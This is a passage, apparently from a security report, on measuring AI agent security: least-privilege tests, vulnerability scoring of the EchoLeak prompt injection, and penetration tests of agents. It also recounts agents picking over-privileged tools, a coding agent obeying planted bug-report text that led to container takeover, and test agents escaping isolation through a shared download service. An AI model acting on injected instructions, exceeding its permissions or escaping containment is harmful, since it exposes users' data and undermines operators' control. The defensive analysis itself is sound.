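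Sharma and colleagues ran 10,471 such tests, based on AgentDojo's user tasks, to compare five defences. Two had almost the same leakage, but the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Tighter permissions therefore don't always make an agent less useful. In the rent task, a defence called Progent allowed the correct change and three incorrect amounts. CaMeL refused all four, presumably because the new amount came from a file that an attacker could have edited.

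Ajar labels which calls a task needs, but AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of those labels. The harm weights are as subjective as those used to measure an attack surface. The leakage also varied with the model behind the defence, and even when Sharma and colleagues repeated the same questions. If a model decides which permissions a task needs, least privilege has to be estimated from repeated runs, like an attack success rate.

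Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models a choice of six tools, any of which could do the job, in 544 scenarios. Three of the tools had more privilege than necessary. Six models used one of these in over 30% of scenarios while a safer tool was still available. Temporary faults made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 35 after two safer tools had failed. (Yang and colleagues also use the abbreviation PED, but for the number of safer tools an agent tries first.)

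*OverAct* (2026) measures similar behaviour by dividing the number of tools an agent uses by the number it needs. An agent that uses three tools where one would do scores 3. The score doesn't depend on what the extra tools access, so reading the weather counts the same as reading the user's medical records.

### Which practices carry over

Least privilege and isolation carry over from IT security more fully than test scores do, because their effect doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. If the email assistant has no way to send data out, no injection can make it leak a message, just as no SQL injection works on a parameterised query. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies six of 11 real attacks on agents as involving excessive privilege, and all 11 as involving data flowing where it should not. The paper analyses attacks chosen as examples, with hindsight, so it doesn't show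 how many future attacks these principles would stop.

Isolation also has to work in practice. The same paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, broke out of their isolated environments. They used a shared service for downloading software to reach the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI. Blocking direct connections was not enough because the shared service could make connections for the agents. Anyone claiming that an agent is isolated should therefore check every indirect route, and testers should still try to break the isolation.

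Access review, in which staff regularly check who has which permissions, needs more change. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses the risk from chains of actions. An agent might have no access to salary records but be able to approve another agent's request for them. Reviewers therefore need to check what an agent can reach through its tools and other agents, which a graph like the one for PED can show.

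An agent's permissions also have to change with the task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can request a fixed list of permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no such developer to set the policy, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know little about security.

A common objection is that agents are useful because they have broad access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts that agents' value lies in their flexibility, which it says tempts developers to grant many permissions at the start. It recommends judging a least-privilege system by the attacks it prevents and also by the actions it wrongly refuses, the delays it causes and the burden it places on users.

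The objection is convincing for a request such as "deal with whatever my landlord needs", because nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. It is much weaker for a summary of unread mail, which never requires send_mail, even if the same user needs that tool an hour later. A developer can start each task with few permissions and have the agent ask for more, but a user who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading.

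## Expert severity scores and vulnerability records

Even an agent with few permissions will have flaws, and someone has to decide which to fix first. In conventional IT security, three public systems help with this. CVE gives each known flaw an identifier, CVSS rates how severe it is, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it within 30 days. All three cover some agent flaws, but they were designed for ordinary software.

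### Identifiers, severity scores and forecasts

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record contains an identifier such as CVE-2025-32711, a short description of the flaw and links to further information. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that 458 organisations in 40 countries could issue these identifiers by mid-2025. Many of these organisations are software vendors, which write the records for their own products and can add a severity score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may then publish its own score.

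The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. In version 4, a rater chooses a value for each of 11 base metrics:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How hard is the attack? | Attack vector, attack complexity, attack requirements, privileges required, user interaction |
| How badly does it harm the flawed system? | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
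| How badly does it harm other systems? | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |

Each metric has two to four possible values, such as none, low and high. To turn these into a score, FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups. Experts compared typical members of the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. It then fitted the ranking to a scale from 0 to 10, with small adjustments for differences within a group. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0–8.9 is High, 4.0–6.9 is Medium and anything lower is Low. A CVSS score therefore reflects an expert ranking rather than a measured amount of harm.

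The CVSS base score describes what CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* calls "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", not risk. A flaw in a server that a company has switched off keeps its score, although it poses no risk to that company. Users can add threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover their own systems. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that the full set comes much closer to measuring risk. But NVD rates only the base metrics, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* fills in the others with the worst values unless the user changes them.

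SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, as a machine-learning model that uses about 1,400 signals from sources such as exploit databases and dark-web monitoring. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the June 2026 version scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for the previous version. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, ran the test itself. CVSS base scores can't be tested in a comparable way because they aren't predictions.

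### How far raters agree

FIRST intends CVSS scores to be the same regardless of who does the rating. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 196 CVSS users, who each rated four flaws under version 3.1. One flaw let an attacker take over the Chrome browser when the victim loaded a malicious file. About 70% of raters called this a network attack, as FIRST's guidance does, and 30% called it local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which FIRST classifies as local, about 40% chose network.

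Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. If this means they changed at least one of their four ratings, and changes were independent, about one rating in four changed. Wunder and colleagues found that errors depended more on the metrics than on the raters' experience. Their study used metrics that experts had called problematic, so raters may agree more on some others. But it left out the impact metrics because those depend heavily on context, which is a bad sign for scoring agents. Although 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80% considered it useful.

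Official scores for the same flaw can also differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the version 3.1 scores that the NVD and the issuer of the CVE gave to 43,997 flaws, and found that they differed for 26,931 (61%). Counting every flaw that the NVD left unscored as agreement would lower the share to about 37%. When vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to give higher scores, by about 1.2 points after allowing for other factors.

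Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A company that ships a program with extra protection switched on may reasonably rate a flaw as less severe than the program's original developers do. NVD analysts also told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when a description leaves out key facts. But even a single organisation's ratings can be hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft records with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, and the ratings differed within 75 of them.

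Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53787* (2025). The two records have the same description, weakness type and publication date, yet one flaw scores 6.5 and the other 8.2. The flaws may well be different, but a customer can't tell from the description how they differ.

### Scoring EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft published a CVE record for EchoLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security had discovered the flaw. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions, and the victim does not have to open it. When the victim later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with private files, follow the instructions and leak data through a web address that loads automatically.

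The database GCVE (2025) holds both Microsoft's and the NVD's ratings, which use version 3.1:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
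| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Version 3.1 calculates one subscore for how easy the attack is and another for its impact. The first is 3.9 in both cases. The impact is 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for the NVD. If the scope is unchanged, the formula adds the two subscores, and if it has changed, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

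The Scope metric recorded whether an attack harms anything beyond the flawed component. For EchoLeak, the answer depends on whether the victim's mailbox and files count as part of Copilot. Raters will often face this question because agents are designed to access other systems. Version 4 replaces Scope with separate ratings for harm to other systems, which is clearer, but raters still have to decide where one system ends and another begins. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) still lists EchoLeak's version 4 score as pending.

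Two fields fit EchoLeak well, since the attack arrives over the network and the attacker needs no account on the victim's system. The user interaction field is more doubtful. If an attacker plants malicious code on a website and it runs when anyone visits the page, FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, even though the victim does nothing unusual. By the same logic, asking Copilot a question would count too. Changing this value would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5, so defensible ratings of the same flaw range from Medium to Critical.

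CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. The closest is Attack Requirements, new in version 4, which covers attacks that may need several tries to succeed. But it has only two values, so an injection that works nine times in ten could get the same rating as one that works once in a thousand. Readers would learn much more from a tester's success rate and the number of attempts.

The impact metrics have a different problem, because the harm depends on what each customer lets the agent do. Copilot might have access only to routine email at one company but to legal files at another. CVSS can partly handle this through its environmental metrics. A company that has closed every route its agent could use to send data out could lower the confidentiality rating for its own deployment, but it would have to do this itself, after a design analysis to find those routes.

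Updates are the hardest to record. A CVE record normally states which versions of a product are affected. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so the EchoLeak record has a dash in place of a version number and customers have nothing to patch. If a developer retrains its model and the success rate of an injection falls from 60% to 2% per email, the product is still affected and its base score is unchanged. Calling it "affected" doesn't record the improvement, but calling it "fixed" would be wrong, because an attacker who sent 50 emails would still have a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

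CVSS 3.1 let raters record that a fix existed. Microsoft marked EchoLeak as having an official fix and no proven exploit, and those two ratings would lower its score from 9.3 to 8.1. Version 4.0 dropped the field for fixes, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

The other official ratings of EchoLeak have the same uncertainties. The US cybersecurity agency CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then as total three days later, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CISA recorded no exploitation, but on 16 November 2026 EPSS put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of CVEs. Attackers might still try the attack, but no customer can be running an unfixed copy of Copilot, so the forecast is of little use to a customer deciding what to do.

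### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that starts from CVSS and adds points for the way an agent works. In version 0.8 (March 2026), OWASP asks the assessor to rate ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- the range and power of its tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
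- variation in behaviour
- lack of traceable reasoning
- memory that lasts between sessions
- ability to change identity or role
- interaction with other agents
- ability to modify itself

Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 10. The formula is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

Threat is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. Mitigation is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

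In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 ≈ 7.1

The flaw's severity rating rises from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, rather than concentrating on the technical flaw. This advice is sensible, and the list of factors is a useful checklist even for someone who ignores the score.

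The score is sensitive to how assessors rate a single factor. In this example, OWASP gives full marks for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". Its scoring guide reserves full marks for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own prompts or settings. A 0.5 would lower the result to 6.7, which is Medium. If OWASP, which designed the scale, can reasonably be half a point out on one factor, other assessors will probably disagree at least as much.

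The formula also makes flaws harder to tell apart. When the factors add up to 7.5 and the other settings are at their defaults, a CVSS score of 2.0 becomes 7.8 and a score of 9.0 becomes 9.7. AIVSS rates seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical and the other three High, whereas CVSS rates only three Critical. These ratings would give a developer with limited time little help in deciding what to fix first.

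Strong protection, by contrast, multiplies the total by 0.67, so no strongly protected flaw can score above 6.7 or be rated High or Critical, even if it would let an attacker take over a water plant. The score may also count some harms twice. In an example about an agent connected to internal development tools, those connections raise both the CVSS rating for harm to other systems and the factor sum.

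OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. The designers agreed on the value, and OWASP plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work. OWASP's explanation of the AIVSS formula includes no measurements of how closely assessors agree or whether high-scoring flaws lead to more harm. Agreement could be tested by giving the same flaws to many assessors, as Wunder and colleagues did for CVSS. Testing the link to harm would require records of attacks on agents, and would have to show that AIVSS predicts harm better than the CVSS score it starts from.

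### Severity scales for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is harder to score with CVSS because the user is the attacker and the harm may happen elsewhere. Someone who gets a model to write malware, for example, has not stolen data from the model's developer. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed an industry framework for scoring jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5 after a brief suspension. Anthropic later posted a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

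The assessor scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The sum determines the level. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the assessor assigns CJS-0 and stops. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to understate the severity of a jailbreak of its own model, although the developer could still score the four factors too low.

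IT Brief New Zealand gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack scores CJS-4, and getting a simple SQL injection of the kind found in tutorials from a model scores CJS-0.

A jailbreak's severity level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, finding it would have been a major gain for an attacker. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would be rated CJS-0. The reasoning is sound, but it means that each level needs a date and that assessors need to know what other tools can do. CVSS base scores avoid this problem by ignoring what attackers already have, since they are meant to stay constant over time.

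The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, not agent hijacking. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward private messages may do serious damage without giving the attacker any new hacking ability. A company rating this risk would do better to start with the assistant's permissions.

### Which agent flaws get a CVE

Flaws in the software around a model are the clearest candidates for a CVE. The security vendor Penligent lists two CVEs for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that concerned how it loaded projects and handled credentials. A developer can fix such a flaw in the program and tell users which versions are safe.

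EchoLeak and the other Copilot flaws show that a vendor can also issue CVEs for an agent that runs only on its own servers, including for an injection attack. Each of these CVEs covers a particular product. There is no equivalent record for a model's general tendency to follow some planted instructions, and not every jailbreak has one either. For example, Penligent describes a bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without giving it a CVE number. These examples suggest that CVEs generally cover defects that a vendor can tie to a product, rather than weaknesses shared by many models, but vendors have considerable discretion in borderline cases.

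EPSS only makes forecasts about published CVEs, so it can't score a flaw that doesn't have one. Giving every injection a CVE would only partly solve this, because EPSS is also trained on records of exploitation. Attacks on conventional software often leave recognisable traces that outsiders can collect. But an attacker can reword an injection endlessly, and when the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may be the only one with logs of the attack. EPSS would need vendors to share their attack data to make good forecasts about agents.

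### Does established disclosure fit AI?

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in the position paper *Mind the Gap* (2025) that adapting existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail" because flaws in AI systems differ from flaws in software in several ways.

Conventional vulnerability records document that a weakness exists. Researchers already know that almost every model can be fooled, so another record of this adds little. Records of which weaknesses attackers exploit would be more useful. There could also be far more incidents, because each malicious input can be an attack in itself. Companies now bring together engineers, lawyers and communications staff to handle a serious software flaw, but they could not do that for thousands of prompts.

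Disclosure normally gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. If there is no reliable fix, the delay may achieve little, and publication may help attackers. The cause can also be hard to establish, since a fault might come from the training data, a reused model or the surrounding code. Outsiders often can't check, because the model and data are secret. The severity of an error also depends on the product. Confusing red and green matters much less in a supermarket checkout that sorts apples than in a self-driving car.

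Bieringer and colleagues expect agents to make most of these problems worse, because an agent may contain several models and its behaviour depends on its tools and surroundings. They knew of no reporting procedure that captured all the information needed to reproduce such a flaw.

One proposal is for organisations to collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, called disclosure datasets, so that developers can strengthen their systems together. If a model is secret, a researcher could demonstrate the underlying cause of a vulnerability on a public model. An independent body would check the reports, protect confidential details and publish the results in a machine-readable format.

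Shared datasets would help developers test for known attacks, but they would have the same weakness as any fixed benchmark. Attackers who obtained a dataset could also use its attacks on systems that didn't yet defend against them.

The countless ways to word an attack on an agent are a weaker objection to vulnerability records than they seem. An SQL injection can also be written in countless ways, but a CVE covers the flaw in the product, not each string of text. An agent's record could likewise describe a route, such as "text in an incoming email can make the assistant send private files to an outside address". If the vendor closes the route, every wording of the attack stops working and the record can mark the flaw as fixed. EchoLeak also shows that vendors, researchers and customers can use existing records to refer to a flaw in a hosted agent by the same name, even when they disagree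 about its severity.

The objection about fixes is much stronger when the only remedy is retraining the model. For those flaws, a CVE record would also need to list the exact model and harness, the agent's tools and permissions, and the number of attempts and successes before and after the change. For the email assistant, an entry might record that an injection succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts before an update and 1 of 50 afterwards, when the assistant had permission to send mail to anyone. A customer who had restricted outgoing mail could see that the entry didn't describe their system, and a researcher could repeat the test after the next update.

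## Evidence from deployed agents

Penetration testers attack a working system to find out how far an attacker could get by combining flaws, which a record of one flaw doesn't show. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents in 2025.

### Two penetration tests

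The first agent helped developers fix bugs in software projects on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the agent copied the project's code, looked for the cause and posted a suggested fix. The testers mainly considered attacks by an outsider who could write bug reports and comments but couldn't change the code. The testers could read the agent's source code and worked on an isolated copy of the service. They believed a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information.

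Testers planted false error messages in a bug report. When the report contradicted the code, the agent often treated the report as correct and edited its own copy of the code to match, which distorted the repair it suggested. Formatting tricks hid the planted instructions from the developer who tagged the report, but the agent read the raw text. The agent could run only approved commands, but some of these could start other programs, and the testers used them to take control of the container the agent ran in. From there, they could reach stored copies of other projects.

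The second system was a platform on which users build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would connect the platform to their own server, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The testers didn't need the model to run code, because a debugging page ran users' code directly. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and held certificates and details of internal services. It also kept files from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one user's data to another.

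Eykholt and colleagues don't count flaws by type. Sorting the ones they describe by what a developer would have to change gives a rough tally:

| System | Flaws in the model | Flaws in ordinary software and configuration |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub agent | Relies on planted text | Passes hidden text to the model; gives detailed replies that help attackers refine failed attempts; command filter is easy to bypass; weak isolation |
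| Agent builder | Runs code it has identified as unsafe | Debugging page bypasses the model; no limits on outgoing connections; access to host resources; leftover certificates and system details; files persist between sessions |
| Total | 2 | 9 |

Another analyst might split "weak isolation" into two or three flaws, but most of the flaws would still be in ordinary software. But the tally understates the model's part in the GitHub attack. The outsider could reach the command filter only by getting the model to follow planted text. The ordinary flaws then let the outsider use the misled model to take control of the container. The attack on the agent builder required no injection.

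Two systems are too few to show how common such flaws are, and the testers report no success rates. Their explanation of why the existing controls failed is probably more useful to other developers. The GitHub agent's developers had argued that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but that person couldn't see the hidden instructions. They had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

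Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. By default, its main session runs outside an isolated container and with the user's privileges. In theory, an injection could make OpenClaw change its settings and turn off its protections. A company that measures such an agent from its logs should therefore store the logs where the agent can't edit them.

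### Time to detect and time to contain

Conventional IT security teams measure how quickly they detect and contain incidents. *Time to detect* runs from the start of an incident until someone notices it or it triggers an alarm, while *time to contain* runs until the incident can do no further harm. Dehghantanha recommends measuring time to contain in drills with harmless incidents and reporting the median and the slowest results.

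Suppose a company runs drills with its email assistant. At random times, the security team makes a test copy of the assistant forward decoy messages to an address the company controls. The team triggers this directly, because a planted instruction might fail and leave nothing to time. Ten drills, sorted by time to contain, give these results in minutes:

| Drill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
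|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 35 | 170 |
| Time to contain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 48 | 185 |

Across the ten drills, the median time to contain was 7 minutes, the 90th percentile was 48, and the slowest took 185. The mean, 28 minutes, describes neither the usual response nor the worst one well. In both slow drills, most of the time passed before anyone noticed, so the company would gain more from better alarms than from a faster off switch.

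Ten drills reveal little about rare failures. If one response in 20 takes more than three hours, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten drills will include none of them. The company would need 59 drills for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It should also include drills that nobody notices in the results. If the team gives up after eight hours, the company should record the result as "more than eight hours", because leaving it out would make the company look faster than it is.

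Containing a compromised agent can take more steps than disconnecting an infected laptop. Staff may have to revoke the agent's access to several services, stop jobs it has started elsewhere and delete notes the attacker planted in its memory. If one of those notes survives, the attack can resume in the next session, so the incident does not yet count as contained.

### When the data leaves first

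An email takes less than a second to send, so even a three-minute response comes too late to stop the first message. This is a serious objection to using response time as a measure of safety against data theft. A more useful question is how much data can leave before the response:

messages lost ≤ sending rate × time to contain

If the assistant can send 20 messages a minute, it could leak 140 in the median drill and 3,700 in the slowest. Dehghantanha recommends restricting where an agent can send data and capping the size and rate of its output. With a cap of 10 messages in any hour, the assistant could leak at most 40 in the slowest drill, about 99% fewer, even if staff respond no faster.

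Delaying messages can also make the response time matter again. If the assistant had held every message to a new address for ten minutes, the company would have stopped the first message in seven of the ten drills. Users would have to accept the delay, and the company would have to decide which messages justify it.

A cap is little help if the first message contains a password. For a secret that small, the company needs to know whether the assistant can read it and has any way to send it out. An analyst can determine both from the design. If the password leaks, the time that matters is how long someone takes to change it. Time to contain is still a good measure for harm that builds up, such as deleted files, repeated payments or a growing computing bill.

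### Patch half-life

After an incident, developers have to fix the flaw and users have to install the fix. Dehghantanha measures this with the *patch half-life*, the time it takes for the number of vulnerable installations to fall by half. If that number keeps halving at the same pace, then

share still vulnerable after t days = 2^(−t / half-life)

The share of installations still vulnerable matters most when the details of a flaw become public. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will publish full technical details of flaws it finds in other people's software 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. The change applies to flaws reported from January 2027. With a half-life of 30 days, 50% of installations would still be vulnerable at publication, compared with 35% under the old rule. With a half-life of 10 days,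 the shares would be 12.5% and 4%. Anthropic's reason is that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time.

Patch half-life carries over well to agent software that users install themselves. When a vendor hosts the agent, every customer gets the fix at once, so the useful measure is how long the vendor took to release it. It is harder to tell when a weakness in the model has been fixed, because retraining may only make an attack less likely to work. The vendor could count the weakness as fixed once the attack success rate falls below a stated level, but the result would depend on which attacks it used.

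*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an old attack fails against an updated agent, the tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits. The paper therefore describes an automated red team that records why each attack worked, what conditions it needed and what evidence would disprove the explanation, so that a tester can write a new attack on the same weakness. The red team attacks production coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Across 18 combinations of scenario, model and agent, the weaknesses fell into eight families. Some recurred in both agents, and others appeared only in particular settings.

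### Actions outside the agent's role

The *out-of-role action rate* is the share of an agent's actions that its written role doesn't allow. If the email assistant takes 10,000 actions in a month and 12 are outside its role, the rate is 0.12%. A sudden rise may mean that someone has hijacked the agent, or only that the written role no longer matches its work.

Dehghantanha's version of the rate counts only actions the agent carries out. If the harness blocks every forbidden call, the rate will be zero even during an attack, so operators should count blocked attempts separately. The rate also misses attacks that use only permitted actions, such as forwarding private mail to an approved colleague whose account the attacker has taken over. Routine work lowers the rate too, because it adds permitted actions to the total. For example, 12 forbidden actions among 100,000 give a rate of only 0.012%.

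### Expected loss under attack

Dehghantanha also proposes estimating the average bill that a given attacker could run up in a fixed period. Annualised loss expectancy requires a guess at how often attacks happen, but this measure assumes that the attack is under way. Suppose planted text traps the assistant in a loop in 30% of attempts, and the loop costs $2 a minute. Over one hour, the expected loss per attempt is

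0.3 × 60 × $2 = $36

If the harness stops the assistant once it has spent $20, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × $20 = $6. This figure is more reliable than most estimates of security losses because a tester can measure both the success rate and the cost. It covers only computing, storage and similar charges, which have known prices. Adding the cost of a leaked contract would require guesswork.

### Which agents the company can see

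These figures cover only the agents that a company knows about. To calculate the share of agents inventoried, the company also needs to estimate how many are missing from its list, and an independent search can help. If the inventory lists 120 agents and a search of access permission records finds 90, of which 60 are on the list, the inventory probably covers about two-thirds of all agents. That suggests a total of around 180. The estimate assumes that the search finds listed and unlisted agents equally easily. Both the inventory and the search might miss an agent that an employee runs under a personal account.

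An agent on the list may still lack usable logs. Eykholt and colleagues found that systems didn't always record an agent's reasoning and tool calls, which investigators need to work out why it misbehaved. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the completeness of these records among the measures an operator should track. An operator can check completeness by comparing the records with another system's logs. If the mail server shows that the assistant sent 1,000 messages and the assistant's own log contains 940 of them, the log is 94% complete for that action.

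### What counts of flaws measure

There is far more data on flaws in software generally than on flaws in agents, and the 2026 figures show how hard such counts are to interpret. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 CVEs had been published that year by mid-November.

Counts of exploited flaws differ between sources. For January to August 2026, Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, lists 57,883 published CVEs and 674 flaws that at least one of several catalogues added as exploited. Google counted 141 flaws that both became public and were attacked in those eight months (Greig, 2026). Dividing each count by the number of published CVEs gives 1.2% and 0.24%.

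Zero Day Clock advises against dividing these numbers. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases the number of records without making software less secure. The catalogues also date a flaw by when they listed it, so some of the 674 may have become public in earlier years. Epoch AI counts only flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, which makes its trend more consistent but leaves out everyone else's reports.

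Counts of fixes are just as sensitive to definitions. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws, and outside security firms check some of the results before the people who maintain the software hear about them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
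| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% were fixed, compared with 12% by the dashboard's figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the ledger's "fixed" label, whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix.

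Depending on the source, fixes also appear either to be speeding up or to have almost stopped. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, or 6%, and the dashboard's share doubled from there in under six months. But in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217 between early September and early November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its counts, which lowered three of its totals between October and November.

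Even with stable definitions, dividing fixes by reports is misleading when reports are increasing. Suppose maintainers always fix half of reported flaws within three months. If they receive 100 reports in early January and another 1,000 in early April, their total just after the second batch arrives will be about 50 fixed of 1,100, or less than 5%, although they are working as fast as before. A fairer measure would group flaws by the month they were reported and compare the share of each group fixed after the same number of days.

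The number of confirmed flaws depends partly on how many people are available to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that human capacity was the bottleneck. Hiring more reviewers would raise the count even if the software and the models stayed the same.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates and gave priority to the most serious. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and had yet to decide on nine. Both results can be true because Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic also counts a real bug as confirmed even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it.

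A released patch doesn't show that users have installed it or that the report led to it. VulnCheck found cases where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. Both companies have a commercial interest in the numbers, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

If a red team announced "500 injections found, 480 fixed" for an agent, readers would have the same doubts. They would need to know how many of the 500 were distinct, who confirmed them, what counted as fixed, and how many customers were running the corrected version.

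### Attacks on agents in use

For conventional software, security companies can observe some attacks by putting decoy systems online. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoys that VulnCheck set up in seven countries in November to imitate a medical records system with newly published flaws. The first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses, so there were probably far fewer attackers than attacks. None of the eight flaws under attack was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so a flaw's absence from such a list is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

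Comparable public data on attacks against deployed agents is hard to find. A company could collect some by connecting an email assistant to a decoy mailbox filled with false passwords. Any attempt to use one of the passwords would reveal a successful theft. The decoy would mostly catch attackers who write to many addresses, because someone who wanted one executive's messages would have no reason to contact it.

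Most of what the public learns about deployed agents comes from researchers' demonstrations. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could trigger Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by imitating a mouse click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether clicks were real before starting one of nine built-in tasks, and would read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

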